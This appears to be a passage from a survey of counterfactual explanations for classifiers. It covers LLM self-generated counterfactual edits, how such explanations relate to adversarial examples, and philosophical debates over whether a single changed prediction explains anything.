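*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, by Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), reaches a more favourable conclusion. They tested four Llama 3 models and six Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs. For the pairs, the model only had to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Each model classified a text, edited it to get the opposite label, and then classified the result. The table shows the flip rate, averaged over three kinds of prompt.

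| Task | Family | Smallest model (1B or 1.5B) | 7B or 8B | Largest model (70B or 72B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama | 4% | 90% | 89% |
| Film reviews | Qwen | 12% | 74% | 87% |
| Sentence pairs | Llama | 20% | 63% | 89% |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen | 51% | 84% | 94% |

In a regression over all the settings, each doubling of model size was associated with a flip rate about 12 percentage points higher. The edits also stayed fairly close to the originals. Kalyvas and colleagues measure closeness as 1 minus the ratio of edit distance to the length of the longer text. With the simplest prompt, the largest models scored between 0.77 and 0.88.

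They also measured whether the models changed the words that matter to people. In both datasets, human annotators had marked the passages that support the gold label. Evidence-supported modification precision, or ESMP, is the share of a model's changes that fall inside these passages:

ESMP = changes inside marked passages / all changes.

Suppose an annotator marked only "superb" in the invented film review. An edit that replaces "superb" with "awful" and "but" with "and" has an ESMP of 0.5. On the real film reviews, ESMP rose from 0.33 for the smallest Llama model to 0.50 for the largest, and from 0.30 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.58 for the largest. Even the largest models therefore made at least two-fifths of their changes outside the marked passages.

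A high ESMP shows agreement with people but doesn't show that the explanation describes the model accurately. The "movie" edit would have an ESMP of 0 even though it exposes a fault in the invented classifier.

One of the three prompts asked the model to list the words that had caused its label and then change only words from that list. This rationale-guided prompt gave the closest edits of the three in 15 of 20 settings and the highest ESMP, also in 15 of 20. Kalyvas and colleagues write that it lowered the flip rate, which they call faithfulness, and conclude that such edits may reflect the structure of the prompt more than the model's decision.

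Their figures only partly support this. The average flip rate was 63% with the rationale-guided prompt, 65% when the model wrote its edit in the same conversation as its first prediction, and 62% with the simplest prompt. Asking for rationales lowered the rate for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks, by up to 11 points compared with the simplest prompt, but raised it from 80% to 94% for Llama 8B on film reviews. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also had mixed results with a similar prompt. It cut the validity of Llama 70B's edits from 90% to 47% on decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, but raised the validity of Mistral Small's edits from 0% to over 70% on the mathematics problems.

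### Why size matters in one study and not in the other

Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and the quality of its edits, whereas Kalyvas and colleagues call model size the strongest determinant. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. The smallest model Mayne and colleagues tested has 27 billion parameters, while most of the improvement Kalyvas and colleagues observed came below that size. Between Qwen 32B and Qwen 72B, the average flip rate went from 89% to 87% on film reviews and stayed at 94% on sentence pairs. The average gain of 12 points per doubling in size combines a steep rise among smaller models with a plateau among larger ones, so it gives no reason to expect further gains from even larger models.

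Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to produce valid edits more often. They compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on six datasets. With the simpler of their two prompts, however, the larger model produced valid edits more often in 12 of the 18 comparisons and tied in one.

The tasks also require different knowledge. In the invented film review, "awful" puts the total far below the boundary, and a model could choose it just by knowing what the word means. The model would have to know roughly where the boundary is to choose "good", which flips the label, over "great", which doesn't. Many words like "awful" fit a film review, so a larger model can raise its flip rate by writing better English and following instructions more reliably. The simplest prompt used by Kalyvas and colleagues asks for a text that "the classifier" would label differently,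 without telling the model that it is the classifier.

As with MiCE's edits, an edit's closeness to the original doesn't show how close it is to the smallest valid edit. Kalyvas and colleagues say they don't claim their edits are the smallest possible. A closeness score can also be high because the model barely changed the text. With the rationale-guided prompt, the smallest Llama had a closeness of 0.83 on film reviews but flipped only 3.5% of its predictions.

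The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Large models can usually edit a text so that their own label for it changes, and they can do so without rewriting all of it. But in the cases where Mayne and colleagues could check for the smallest edit, the models rarely found it.

None of these studies tested a frontier model released in 2026. The newest models Mayne and colleagues used were the April 2025 versions of GPT-4.1 and o3, and Kalyvas and colleagues used open models from older families. Current models may do better. Testing them on the house prices would take 1,600 classifications and 1,600 edits per prompt.

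### Checking the edit before showing it

A user can check a model's first counterfactual instead of trusting it. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, asked three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to explain their labels for food recalls and film reviews. One critic noted hints that the film could be a blast, but added, "Alas, these are only hints." Llama 3 labelled the review negative and, when asked for a version that would flip its assessment, replaced that sentence with "And indeed, these are more than just hints." Randl and colleagues concluded that such edits can be faithful and close to the original, but that each needs a validity check.

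A later paper, *Mind the Gap* (Randl et al., 2025), samples several edits with the model's randomness turned up and checks each one. It also gives a formula for the number of attempts needed. On average, the method was 16 times faster than SHAP, a common way of scoring the importance of words.

The benefit of more attempts depends on how much they differ. Validity on the income task averaged 36% under the minimal prompt. If each attempt independently had that chance of being valid, the chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.64⁵, or 89%. But if a model always changes too little, all five attempts will fail for any input far from the decision boundary.

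This check turns the procedure into an external search in which the classifier also generates the candidates, so validity no longer depends on how well the model predicts its own output.

Training might improve that knowledge. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) studies such training for three kinds of self-explanation, including counterfactuals. But a model trained to pass the validity test could learn to make larger edits instead, as o3 did when it returned the largest house. Madsen and colleagues suggest training a model on counterfactuals alone and testing whether its other kinds of explanation improve.

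## Why the same formula also defines adversarial examples

The search for the nearest input with a different label was not new when Wachter and colleagues proposed it as a way to explain decisions. Since 2014, researchers had been using it on neural networks to produce adversarial examples, which they regarded as baffling failures. Browne and Swift ask how one computation can make a decision understandable to anyone and also expose behaviour that nobody can make sense of. Their puzzle has four premises:

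1. A counterfactual explanation presents the nearest input to which the model gives a different label.
2. An adversarial example is the nearest input to which the model gives a different label.
3. Counterfactual explanations help people understand the original prediction.
4. Adversarial examples do not.

It follows that the same input both does and does not help people understand the prediction, which is a contradiction, so at least one premise must be false or incomplete. Researchers have proposed that counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples in their distance from the original input, whether they could really occur, what the changed features mean, whether the new label is wrong, or the purpose of the search.

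### How similar the results are

Two programs can share a formula and still return different inputs because they solve it differently. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) works out when the results coincide. It compares the method of Wachter and colleagues with two well-known adversarial attacks, one of them DeepFool.

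Suppose a bank's score is 3 times one feature plus 4 times another plus a constant, and the bank refuses applicants who score below 0. For an applicant at −5, the shortest route to 0 is to raise the first feature by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, since 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. DeepFool returns this nearest point. The counterfactual method changes the input by

(t − g(x)) · w / (|w|² + λ),

where g(x) is the applicant's score, t the target score, w the list of weights (3 and 4) and λ the importance of staying close to the original. If t is 0 and λ is almost 0, the change is again 0.6 and 0.8.

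The methods therefore agree if the model is linear near the input, both methods aim for the decision boundary, and their settings match. Pawelczyk and colleagues give a different value for λ, |w|²/(|w|² − 1), but it doesn't follow from their formula and would leave the applicant at −0.2.

The paper gives an upper limit on how far apart the two results can be when the settings don't match. The limit is lower for inputs whose score is already close to the target. With λ at 25, for instance, the counterfactual method goes half as far as DeepFool and the two results are 0.5 apart, but for an applicant who starts at −1, they would be only 0.1 apart.

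In a second pair of methods, an attack and an explanation method both search the internal codes of a generative model, which turns each code into a realistic data point. The two have the same objective if they use the same generative model and hold no features fixed.

Pawelczyk and colleagues checked their limits on income, bail and credit data, and no result exceeded them. They also ranked features by how much each method changed them. For a neural network trained on the bail data, the rankings from DeepFool and the counterfactual method had an average correlation of 0.97, where 1 means the same order. The researchers ask whether a decision-maker who issues counterfactual explanations is tricking their own model.

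These results don't carry over directly to text, because an edit can't move 0.6 of the way from one word to another. But counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples overlap there too. McAleese and Keane tested HotFlip as a method for counterfactual explanation, and Madsen and colleagues include it in their survey as a method for producing adversarial examples.

### Distance

Wachter and colleagues called one definition of an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". They object that research on adversarial examples uses unsuitable distances, which favour tiny changes to many variables. If distance is the sum of squared changes, altering 100 pixels by 1 unit each gives a distance of 100, while altering a single pixel by 100 units gives 10,000. If it is the sum of absolute changes, both distances are 100. Wachter and colleagues prefer the sum of absolute changes,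 scaled by how much each variable normally varies, because it tends to give solutions that change only a few variables and are easier to communicate.

Browne and Swift agree that explanations should mention few things, but they deny that this is enough. They cite an attack by Su and colleagues that changed one pixel and in most cases made a network assign the image to at least one wrong class. Anyone can see which pixel changed, but that doesn't explain the new label.

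Distance doesn't distinguish a counterfactual explanation from an adversarial example in the film review either. Changing "superb" to "good" and changing "film" to "movie" both replace one word. A distance based on meaning would be worse, because it puts the "movie" version closest to the original.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, adds that the right distance measure depends on the user's goal. An attacker may want realistic inputs, and a person who asks for an explanation may want to learn how to deceive the system. He does see one difference, which is that a counterfactual has to be the nearest input with a different label, whereas an adversarial example only has to be near enough for the attacker's purpose.

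Freiesleben's reason is that an input slightly farther away may include a change that did nothing. If it differs from the nearest one only in the applicant's gender, the applicant will think that gender affected the decision. He regards this difference as minor, and says inputs that are close but not closest may still give relevant explanations. Applied strictly, his definition would exclude many of MiCE's edits, since people found smaller ones for some of the same reviews.

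### Inputs that could really occur

Wachter and colleagues also suggest that adversarial images lie slightly outside the "space of real-images", and they conclude that a counterfactual must come from a world that is possible as well as close. The out-of-distribution argument for fluent edits is similar.

Browne and Swift concede that such a precise pattern of noise is unlikely to arise by chance. But they point out that manipulated images are everywhere, and that adversarial images still work when printed and photographed with a poor camera. Such inputs can therefore occur in the actual world, because an attacker can put one in front of a camera.

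The condition helps even less with text. People often misspell words, and "The movie is slow but the acting is superb" is as ordinary a sentence as the original. Requiring fluent and plausible text would rule out random characters and broken sentences, but not this edit.

### Features that people understand

Browne and Swift answer that an explanation needs features that mean something to the person who receives it, such as income, grade average or body-mass index, but not the redness of one pixel. The features needn't be good reasons for the decision. They write that a counterfactual showing that race, gender or age decided a job application is explanatory, even if it only justifies disregarding the result.

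They propose explaining image classifiers by looking for meaning inside the network. In an example they call contrived, a network labels a picture "building" but would have labelled it "car" if a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps had been more active. By 2020, when they wrote, researchers had found few neurons with such clear meanings. A less clear one responded to cats and foxes but also to cars.

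Freiesleben objects that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples can't be distinguished by whether the changed features have meaning. In his example, a loan applicant gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The claim is a deception even though everyone understands what a pet is. He also cites Ballet and colleagues, who produced adversarial examples for tabular data by changing features that experts consider irrelevant to the decision.

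Both sides of this dispute have a counterpart in text, where letters have little meaning of their own and words have a lot. Suppose the reviewer had typed "supurb". The invented classifier has no weight for this word and treats it as 0:

−0.2 − 1.1 + 0.1 = −1.2

The label is now negative. The prediction would have been different if the fourth letter of the ninth word had been a "u", but nobody would accept this as the reason for the positive label. The edit fails the test of meaning. A much better explanation would be that the classifier ignores words outside its vocabulary, but one misspelling isn't enough to establish that.

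Everybody understands the words "film" and "movie", so this edit passes, just as the pets do. If Browne and Swift are right, the edit explains the prediction the same way a counterfactual citing an applicant's race does.

### Whether the new label is wrong

Freiesleben thinks most researchers have overlooked the obvious difference, that a model must misclassify an input for it to be an adversarial example. He imagines a perfect image classifier. For a picture of a 3, the nearest picture that it labels 9 really shows a 9. The classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two concepts must differ.

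His definitions are as follows, where y(x′) is the true label and ε is the largest distance the attacker will accept:

- x′ is a counterfactual to x if d(x, x′) is as small as possible subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- x′ is an adversarial to x if d(x, x′) < ε, f(x′) ≠ f(x) and f(x′) ≠ y(x′).

An input can be both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. The classifier's label for a counterfactual may be right or wrong, but an input is adversarial only if the classifier mislabels it.

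Madsen and colleagues instead say that an adversarial example should have the same gold label as the original and a counterfactual example a different one, so no edit can be both. The table applies the two criteria to edits that all change the invented classifier's prediction from positive to negative. The last row starts from the negative review "The film is slow and the superb acting cannot save it", which the classifier wrongly labels positive with a total of +0.8.

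| Edit | Gold label afterwards | Smallest by word count? | New prediction wrong? | Gold label changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb → supurb | positive | yes | yes | no |
| film → movie | positive | yes | yes | no |
| superb → good | probably positive | yes | probably | probably not |
| but → and, superb → awful | negative | no | no | yes |
| film → movie, hostile review | negative | yes | no | no |

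By Freiesleben's definitions, the "supurb" and "movie" edits, and probably the "good" edit, are both counterfactuals and adversarial examples. Madsen and colleagues would call them only adversarial examples. The "awful" edit is a counterfactual for Madsen and colleagues, but for Freiesleben it is neither, because smaller edits also change the prediction.

The criteria differ most clearly on the hostile review. Replacing "film" with "movie" lowers its total to −0.1, so the classifier now gives the right label for a bad reason. Freiesleben would call the result a counterfactual, not an adversarial example, because the predicted label is right. Madsen and colleagues can't call it a counterfactual, because the gold label hasn't changed. It would pass their test for adversarial examples, which requires only a new prediction and an unchanged gold label, but they also describe an adversarial example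 as an input that causes a wrong prediction, and this one doesn't.

The "good" edit changes the word that matters most to the label, and it is small, as the minimality condition favours, but it probably also exposes a classifier error. Keeping errors out of explanations would therefore mean rejecting it. Smaller edits are less likely to change a competent reader's judgement, so minimal edits tend to be adversarial unless the classifier's boundary is in the same place as the reader's.

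Freiesleben gives a related reason why the formula mostly produces errors for images. Training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those with different labels are far apart. An image that is very close to the original but gets a different label from the model is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and that label is unreliable. This problem is less likely in tables with a few meaningful variables.

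A person who wants to act on an explanation has good reason to insist that the true label changes. *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank where a panel of experts can overrule the model. Advice that changes only the model's score does not help an applicant the panel will still refuse. Leemann and colleagues therefore look for changes that alter both the prediction and the true label. In their experiments, whether the result was adversarial often depended more on design choices, such as which model was used, than on whether the algorithm was built for attacks or advice. More robust and accurate models gave less adversarial results.

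True labels take effort to collect, and some inputs don't have one. Freiesleben suggests that adversarials could instead be defined as small changes to causally irrelevant features that unjustly influence the prediction. This would separate the "movie" edit from the "good" edit, because the quality of the acting should affect the label, even if the classifier puts the boundary in the wrong place, whereas the choice between "film" and "movie" should not. Freiesleben admits that the causal knowledge this requires is very hard to obtain in general, though most readers could supply it for a single pair of synonyms.

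### To inform or to deceive

Intent is the simplest proposed difference between adversarial and counterfactual examples, but it is not enough to separate them. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), a thesis, describes adversarial examples as meant to fool the model and counterfactual examples as meant to explain its prediction. But the thesis also measures the accuracy of its own counterfactual examples to confirm that they are "informative and not adversarial", which would be unnecessary if intent settled the matter.

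Freiesleben rejects using intent to distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, because an object's definition should not depend on what someone wants from it. For example, a developer and an attacker who run the same search on the film review get the same sentence.

One could try to judge intent from the text itself by asking whether the change is easy to miss. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) rejects error as the criterion that separates adversarial examples from counterfactuals, and follows the older definition of an adversarial attack as an imperceptible change. For text, *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of methods for interpreting language models, lists typos, extra spaces and punctuation as changes people barely notice. The misspelling "supurb" fits that description. The change to "movie" is harder to classify, because it is obvious to a reader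 who compares the two versions, but someone who reads only the new one would notice nothing unusual.

Purpose matters to the explanation but not to the example, because an edited text explains nothing until somebody offers it as a reason. Freiesleben similarly defines a counterfactual explanation as a counterfactual presented in a way that a person can understand. A text presented this way can still be adversarial.

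### Two verdicts on "movie"

The "movie" edit is fluent, no valid edit changes fewer words, and it changes a word that everyone understands. There is still a good case for calling it adversarial, because the review is as favourable as before and the classifier has made a mistake. Someone who wants to know what would make the review negative learns nothing about negative reviews from this edit.

The edit can also reasonably be called an explanation. The conditional is true, and because only one word changed, that change must have caused the new prediction. A developer learns that the classifier relies on a word unrelated to the reviewer's opinion. The very small MiCE edits that changed only a film's rating were useful for the same reason.

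Wachter and colleagues make a similar argument about race. In their law school data, the search produced counterfactuals that changed the race of Black students, and they take this as evidence that the model's treatment of those students depends on race. They add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

The "movie" edit correctly answers the question "why positive and not negative?", since replacing "film" with "movie" would have brought the total to −0.1. One might still object that the edit explains the classifier but not this prediction, because the review never contained "movie" and "film" contributed nothing to its total. The edit is also a very incomplete explanation. "Superb" contributed +2.0, and a reader who saw only this edit could miss its importance altogether.

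The edit is adversarial because the classifier's new label disagrees with the gold label, but it is also explanatory because the old label depended on the word that changed. Adversarial examples may therefore help people understand a prediction. Madsen and colleagues count them as a type of explanation, though they know of no study that explicitly tests whether such examples help people.

They also note that methods for finding adversarial examples usually offer no control over the direction of the search. In their hypothetical example, replacing "unpredictable" with "unforeseeable" might cause the largest error. A search that stopped there would miss the more interesting evidence of discrimination, which is that replacing a women's chess club with a men's one also changes the label.

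## Whether one changed prediction explains anything

Changing "superb" to "fine" flips the invented film-review classifier's prediction from "positive" to "negative". The edit replaces only the word that contributed most to the positive label, and the sentence still reads naturally. People still disagree about whether even an edit with these properties explains the prediction.

### What made the difference

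The argument that one changed prediction explains something starts from the contrastive question "why p and not q?" Ross and colleagues note that people usually answer this question by citing features that would have led to q if changed in a particular way. A minimal edit identifies such features by construction, and it is meant to keep them few, as people do when they explain. Since the two texts differ only in the edited words, those words must have changed the prediction. Browne and Swift also count selectiveness as an advantage of the method, since a selective explanation gives a reason without revealing the whole algorithm.

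In the pillow-case question, "on the bed" and "in the laundry hamper" call for different edits, and each edit matches an answer a person might give. One might tell someone who expected the bed that only the drawer stores pillow cases that are not in use. Someone who expected the hamper needs to hear that only hampers store pillow cases that are not clean. Ross and colleagues call the information in the edits analogous to that in these answers.

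The analogy is incomplete, though, because the human answers are general statements about where people keep pillow cases, which a listener can apply to other questions. The edit shows only that removing "not" from this question changes the model's answer. The reader has to infer a general statement from it, and the model may never have relied on that statement.

### Woodward's theory and Mr Jones's loan

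White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, build their case for no on the missing general statement. Their argument has four premises:

1. To explain an event is to state its causes and show how it depends on them.
2. This takes a generalisation that relates the causes to the effect, together with counterfactuals that the generalisation supports.
3. The values of the input features cause a model's prediction, so explanations of predictions have to meet the same standard.
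4. A counterfactual example supplies no generalisation.

It follows that a counterfactual example is not a satisfactory explanation on its own.

They support the first premise with a famous counterexample to an older theory that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, and John Jones is such a man, so he avoids pregnancy. The deduction is valid, but it doesn't explain why he avoids pregnancy, because the pills are not the cause.

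The second premise comes from the philosopher James Woodward. On his theory, an explanation of why a variable Y has the value y consists of a generalisation G, which relates changes in another variable X to changes in Y, and the statement that X has the value x. It has to meet three conditions:

- G and the statement about X are at least approximately true.
- According to G, Y takes the value y if an intervention sets X to x.
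- Some intervention would change X to another value x′, and G correctly gives the resulting value y′, which differs from y.

An intervention changes X in a way that can affect Y only through X. An explanation based on interventions lets people answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions.

The third premise is easy to accept for a text classifier, because anyone can perform a nearly ideal intervention by changing one word, keeping the others and running the classifier again.

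White and d'Avila Garcez imagine a Mr Jones, aged 45, who has a degree and earns $32,000. A bank's model turns down his loan application but would have accepted it if he earned $35,000. He can't tell from this whether the model ignores salary below $35,000, or whether $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. He also doesn't learn how much his salary mattered compared with his age and education. In their earlier paper, *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019), they add that years of employment might matter only for people who earn less than $34,000, an interaction that a single counterfactual can't reveal. They ask the reader to imagine physicists who list counterfactuals and never look for the governing equation.

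The fourth premise is the most open to challenge, because Woodward's three conditions are easy to meet. The generalisation "with the other eight words unchanged, 'superb' gives a positive label and 'fine' gives a negative one" meets them, because it is true and gives the right label for both the actual word and one alternative. White and d'Avila Garcez reject anything this small because they require an equation that covers all the direct causes. Without that requirement, the edit explains the prediction, but only slightly. They come close to accepting this when they call counterfactual examples "at best, shallow causal explanations".

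According to *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth* (2019), Woodward's later work with Hitchcock ties the depth of an explanation to the range of circumstances in which its generalisation holds. The generalisation about "superb" and "fine" covers only two texts, so the explanation is shallow by this measure.

*Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) reports that other philosophers are divided too. Durán denies that current methods for explaining AI models give genuine explanations. McDonnell wants explanations to be contrastive and to focus on interventions that people can carry out, and thinks they work better when the causal dependence is robust. A single edit provides a contrast but no evidence that the dependence is robust.

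### Three classifiers and one edit

The objection is easier to assess with more than one classifier. A is the invented classifier. B is identical to A except that "movie" has a weight of 0. C has a bias of +0.8, a weight of −1.7 for "fine" and a weight of 0 for every other word.

| Text | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| original review | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| superb → fine | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
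| film → movie | −0.1 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| superb deleted | −1.2 | −1.2 | +0.8 |

Changing "superb" to "fine" has exactly the same effect on A, B and C, so a user can't tell them apart from this edit, even by comparing the totals as well as the labels. A user who concludes that praise for the acting made the review positive would be right about A and B but wrong about C, which ignores "superb" and only penalises "fine". Deleting "superb" distinguishes C from the other two, and changing "film" to "movie" distinguishes A from B.

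However, no method would return the "movie" edit as a counterfactual explanation of B, because the edit doesn't change B's label. Yet the failed edit would show a developer that B lacks A's fault. A method that reports only label flips leaves out what-if questions whose answer is "nothing would have changed".

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that a counterfactual often concerns a single data point, but people tend to generalise it to unseen and possibly unrelated cases, and may become overconfident as a result.

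### Reasons that hold only here

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe the same weakness in logical terms. In their example, a classifier suggests an outing based on the weather and a friend's favourite activity. For a freezing day and a friend who likes reading, it suggests the cinema. If the friend liked skiing instead, it would suggest the mountains. But on a mild day it suggests the cinema even for a friend who likes skiing, so liking skiing rules out the cinema only in some weather.

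Amgoud and Cooper call such a feature a credulous sufficient reason, and they show that nearly all existing methods return reasons of this type. They contrast it with two stronger types:

- A sceptical sufficient reason is a new value that rules out the original label whatever the rest of the input is. Hot weather rules out the cinema, because the classifier always suggests the beach when it is hot.
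- A sceptical necessary reason is a part of the original input that nobody can replace without changing the label, whatever the replacement. If the suggestion is the beach, hot weather is a reason of this type, because any other temperature leads to another suggestion.

For classifier A, "fine" as the ninth word is only a credulous reason, because "The film is superb and the acting is fine" also has "fine" in ninth place and its total is +2.2. The original review has no necessary reason, because each of its words can be replaced with some other word that keeps the label positive, such as "great" for "superb".

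Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people better because a single one covers every possible replacement. But they also prove that no method can return a necessary reason for every input. This is a serious limitation for text, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words will usually contain some substitute that preserves the label.

### Adding an equation

White and d'Avila Garcez propose a remedy called CLEAR (Counterfactual Local Explanations via Regression), which combines counterfactuals with an equation that describes the model's behaviour near the input. For tables of data, it works as follows:

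1. CLEAR changes one feature at a time, in regular steps, until the model's label flips.
2. It generates 50,000 artificial inputs and records the model's output for each.
3. It selects about 200 of them, in roughly equal numbers per class, to fill the space between the original input and the nearest points beyond the decision boundary.
4. It fits a regression equation to these inputs, which has to give the right output for the original. The equation may contain squares and products of features, so it can represent interactions.
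5. It uses the equation to estimate where each feature would flip the label, and compares the estimate with the true value from the first step. The difference is the fidelity error.

If the errors are large, the user can change the settings or include the true flips in the data for the regression.

In one example, a neural network gives a patient a 0.72 probability of diabetes. The patient's glucose level is 0.24 on a standardised scale, and the label flips when it falls to −1.08. CLEAR's equation puts the flip at −0.72, so it underestimates the necessary change by more than a quarter. The counterfactual is exactly right, but it doesn't show how glucose compares with age or how insulin and age interact. The equation attempts to describe both.

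Errors of this kind are common in methods that fit a simple model around an input. When White and d'Avila Garcez tested LIME on a standard dataset of iris flowers, its equation differed from the model's probability by more than 0.4 in about 20% of explanations. LIME's output doesn't include this error. In their five case studies, CLEAR's equations were on average over 40% more faithful than LIME's, by a measure that White and d'Avila Garcez designed.

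CLEAR would be hard to apply to text. Words don't change in regular steps, and the method assumes that each feature can vary independently, which can produce many broken sentences. The results also depend on the choice of artificial inputs. An equation fitted to versions of the film review with various words deleted would correctly give "superb" +2.0 and "slow" −1.1 for A, and it would expose C. But the equations for A and B would be identical, because none of the versions contains "movie", so a single well-chosen edit does better on this test than a local equation.

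### Modest aims and unreadable equations

White and d'Avila Garcez may expect too much. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand why a decision was reached, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better one. They write that none of these aims requires explaining the algorithm's internal logic. A counterfactual describes how the decision depends on external facts.

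This is a good reply to someone who wants to see inside the model, but CLEAR doesn't show the model's internals either. Its equation relates inputs to outputs, as a counterfactual does, but covers more of them. The reply works best when the aim is to contest a decision. A person who learns that a different race would have changed the result has grounds for a complaint without an equation. The reply works less well when the aim is to understand the decision, which Wachter and colleagues list first.

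One changed prediction doesn't fully show people how to change an outcome. White and d'Avila Garcez cite Karimi and colleagues, who showed that advice from counterfactuals can be infeasible or needlessly demanding because changing one feature may also change others.

Wachter and colleagues also argue that counterfactuals do explain. They start from a condition proposed in the theory of knowledge, that someone knows p only if they would not believe p if it were false. They adapt this to say that q explains S's belief in p if S would not believe p if q were false. The reason can be a bad one; in their example, someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn. White and d'Avila Garcez object that Wachter and colleagues never argue for the step from a condition on knowledge to a theory of explanation. The film review raises a further difficulty. Let q be "the last word is 'superb'". If q were false,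 the last word might be "great", and A would still return "positive". The edit to "fine" shows only that one way of making q false changes the prediction, but the argument requires that A would not return "positive" if q were false.

Another reply is that the equation may be unreadable. White and d'Avila Garcez admit that an accurate equation may contain logistic functions, exponents and interaction terms that most users can't follow. The equation for the diabetes patient has eight features, some of them squared. They propose matching the amount of detail to the user. A data scientist can inspect the equation, while a bank customer might get a bar chart of the most important features and a few counterfactuals.

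That is a substantial concession, because by their own standard the customer never receives a complete explanation, only a summary of one that somebody else has checked. It also means that counterfactuals can be appropriate to show a customer. The remaining objection is that someone should know how far the counterfactuals generalise.

### Several edits instead of one

Wachter and colleagues themselves write that several diverse counterfactuals will often be more informative than the closest one. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, give a reason that doesn't depend on Woodward. A program that returns a single counterfactual has to combine criteria that often conflict, such as closeness and the number of changed features. How it combines them affects which explanation the user sees, yet researchers rarely defend their choice. Since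 the user's needs are usually unknown, Laugel and colleagues think a set of counterfactuals is more likely to meet them.

A set of counterfactuals can also show something that no single one does. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou, 2025) describes a loan applicant who would succeed with $10,000 more income, or with $1,000 more and a different gender. Neither counterfactual alone shows the size of the gender effect, but together they suggest that changing the applicant's gender affects the model's decision about as much as adding $9,000 of income.

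How much a set of counterfactuals adds depends on what its members have in common. "Good", "fine" and the deletion all change the same word in the film review, so these three would not show A's dependence on "movie". Laugel and colleagues found many definitions of diversity in the literature, some of which conflict, each based on its own assumptions about what users need.

Reporting scores would also help. In A, replacing "superb" with "fine" lowers the total by 1.7, and deleting "superb" lowers it by 2.0. A reader who knows that the classifier is linear can work out from these drops that "superb" has a weight of +2.0 and "fine" has a weight of +0.3. With only the labels, the reader could tell only that both edits cross the boundary. The calculation would fail for a neural network, because a word's effect can depend on the words around it.

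Asking for diverse edits therefore means accepting that one edit is not enough. Comparing edits is a way to look for the generalisation that White and d'Avila Garcez find missing.

### What has to stay the same

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) keeps counterfactual explanations but requires them to state the conditions under which they hold. In its example, a bank grants a loan if the applicant's income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and a deposit of 2,500 has 25,000 in savings, so the total is only 200,000.

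The definition of Wachter and colleagues holds all other variables constant, so if savings stay at 25,000, the applicant needs an income of just over 100,000. But a higher income also increases savings, so in practice an income of just over 85,000 is enough. An applicant who hears only the lower figure might think savings don't matter, spend some of them, and be turned down again.

Beckers avoids this misunderstanding by adding two sets of variables to the explanation. The variables in W, which he calls the witness, keep their actual values. Those in N may change in response to other variables, but nobody may interfere with them. "X = x rather than x′" is then a counterfactual explanation of the output y relative to W and N if

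- X = x and the values in W together guarantee y, and
- X = x′ and the same values in W together guarantee a different output,

whatever values the remaining variables take, provided that nobody interferes with N. The explanation is good if no other counterfactual explanation of the same output manages with only part of X, W or N. For the loan, the income is 75,000 rather than just over 85,000, W contains the deposit and N contains the savings.

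Changing one word in a text doesn't cause the others to change. Beckers proves that when inputs are causally independent like this, holding the other variables fixed is equivalent to leaving them alone. Specifying W, the set of words held fixed, is still useful because the explanation must then list what it depends on. For the change from "superb" to "fine" in A, W has to contain all eight other words. If any of them were free to vary, "awful" could replace it and make the original review negative.

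The complete explanation is thus that the review is classified as positive because its last word is "superb" rather than "fine", given the other eight words. This is precise and true, but it doesn't guarantee anything about other reviews. Beckers's definitions make the limits of a counterfactual explicit without extending them. They also assume complete knowledge of the causal model, which he says is notoriously hard to obtain. This is less of a problem for the words in a text, because the classifier determines the label and anyone with access can run it.

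### What the user wants to do

Whether these limits matter depends on the user's purpose. Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou distinguish three purposes and ask whether a counterfactual must be plausible and whether it must be actionable, meaning that the user could really make the change.

| Purpose | Must be plausible? | Must be actionable? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance for a user who wants another outcome | yes | yes |
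| Understanding the system | yes | no |
| Finding vulnerabilities | no | no |

Someone who wants to understand a model needs plausible counterfactuals because unrealistic ones can hide real biases among nonsensical changes. But they should not require the changes to be actionable, since that would exclude changes to race and gender, which many of the biases involve. A security engineer doesn't need edits to be plausible or actionable, so the misspelling "supurb" is a good edit for security testing. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues treat such adversarial examples as a special case of counterfactuals.

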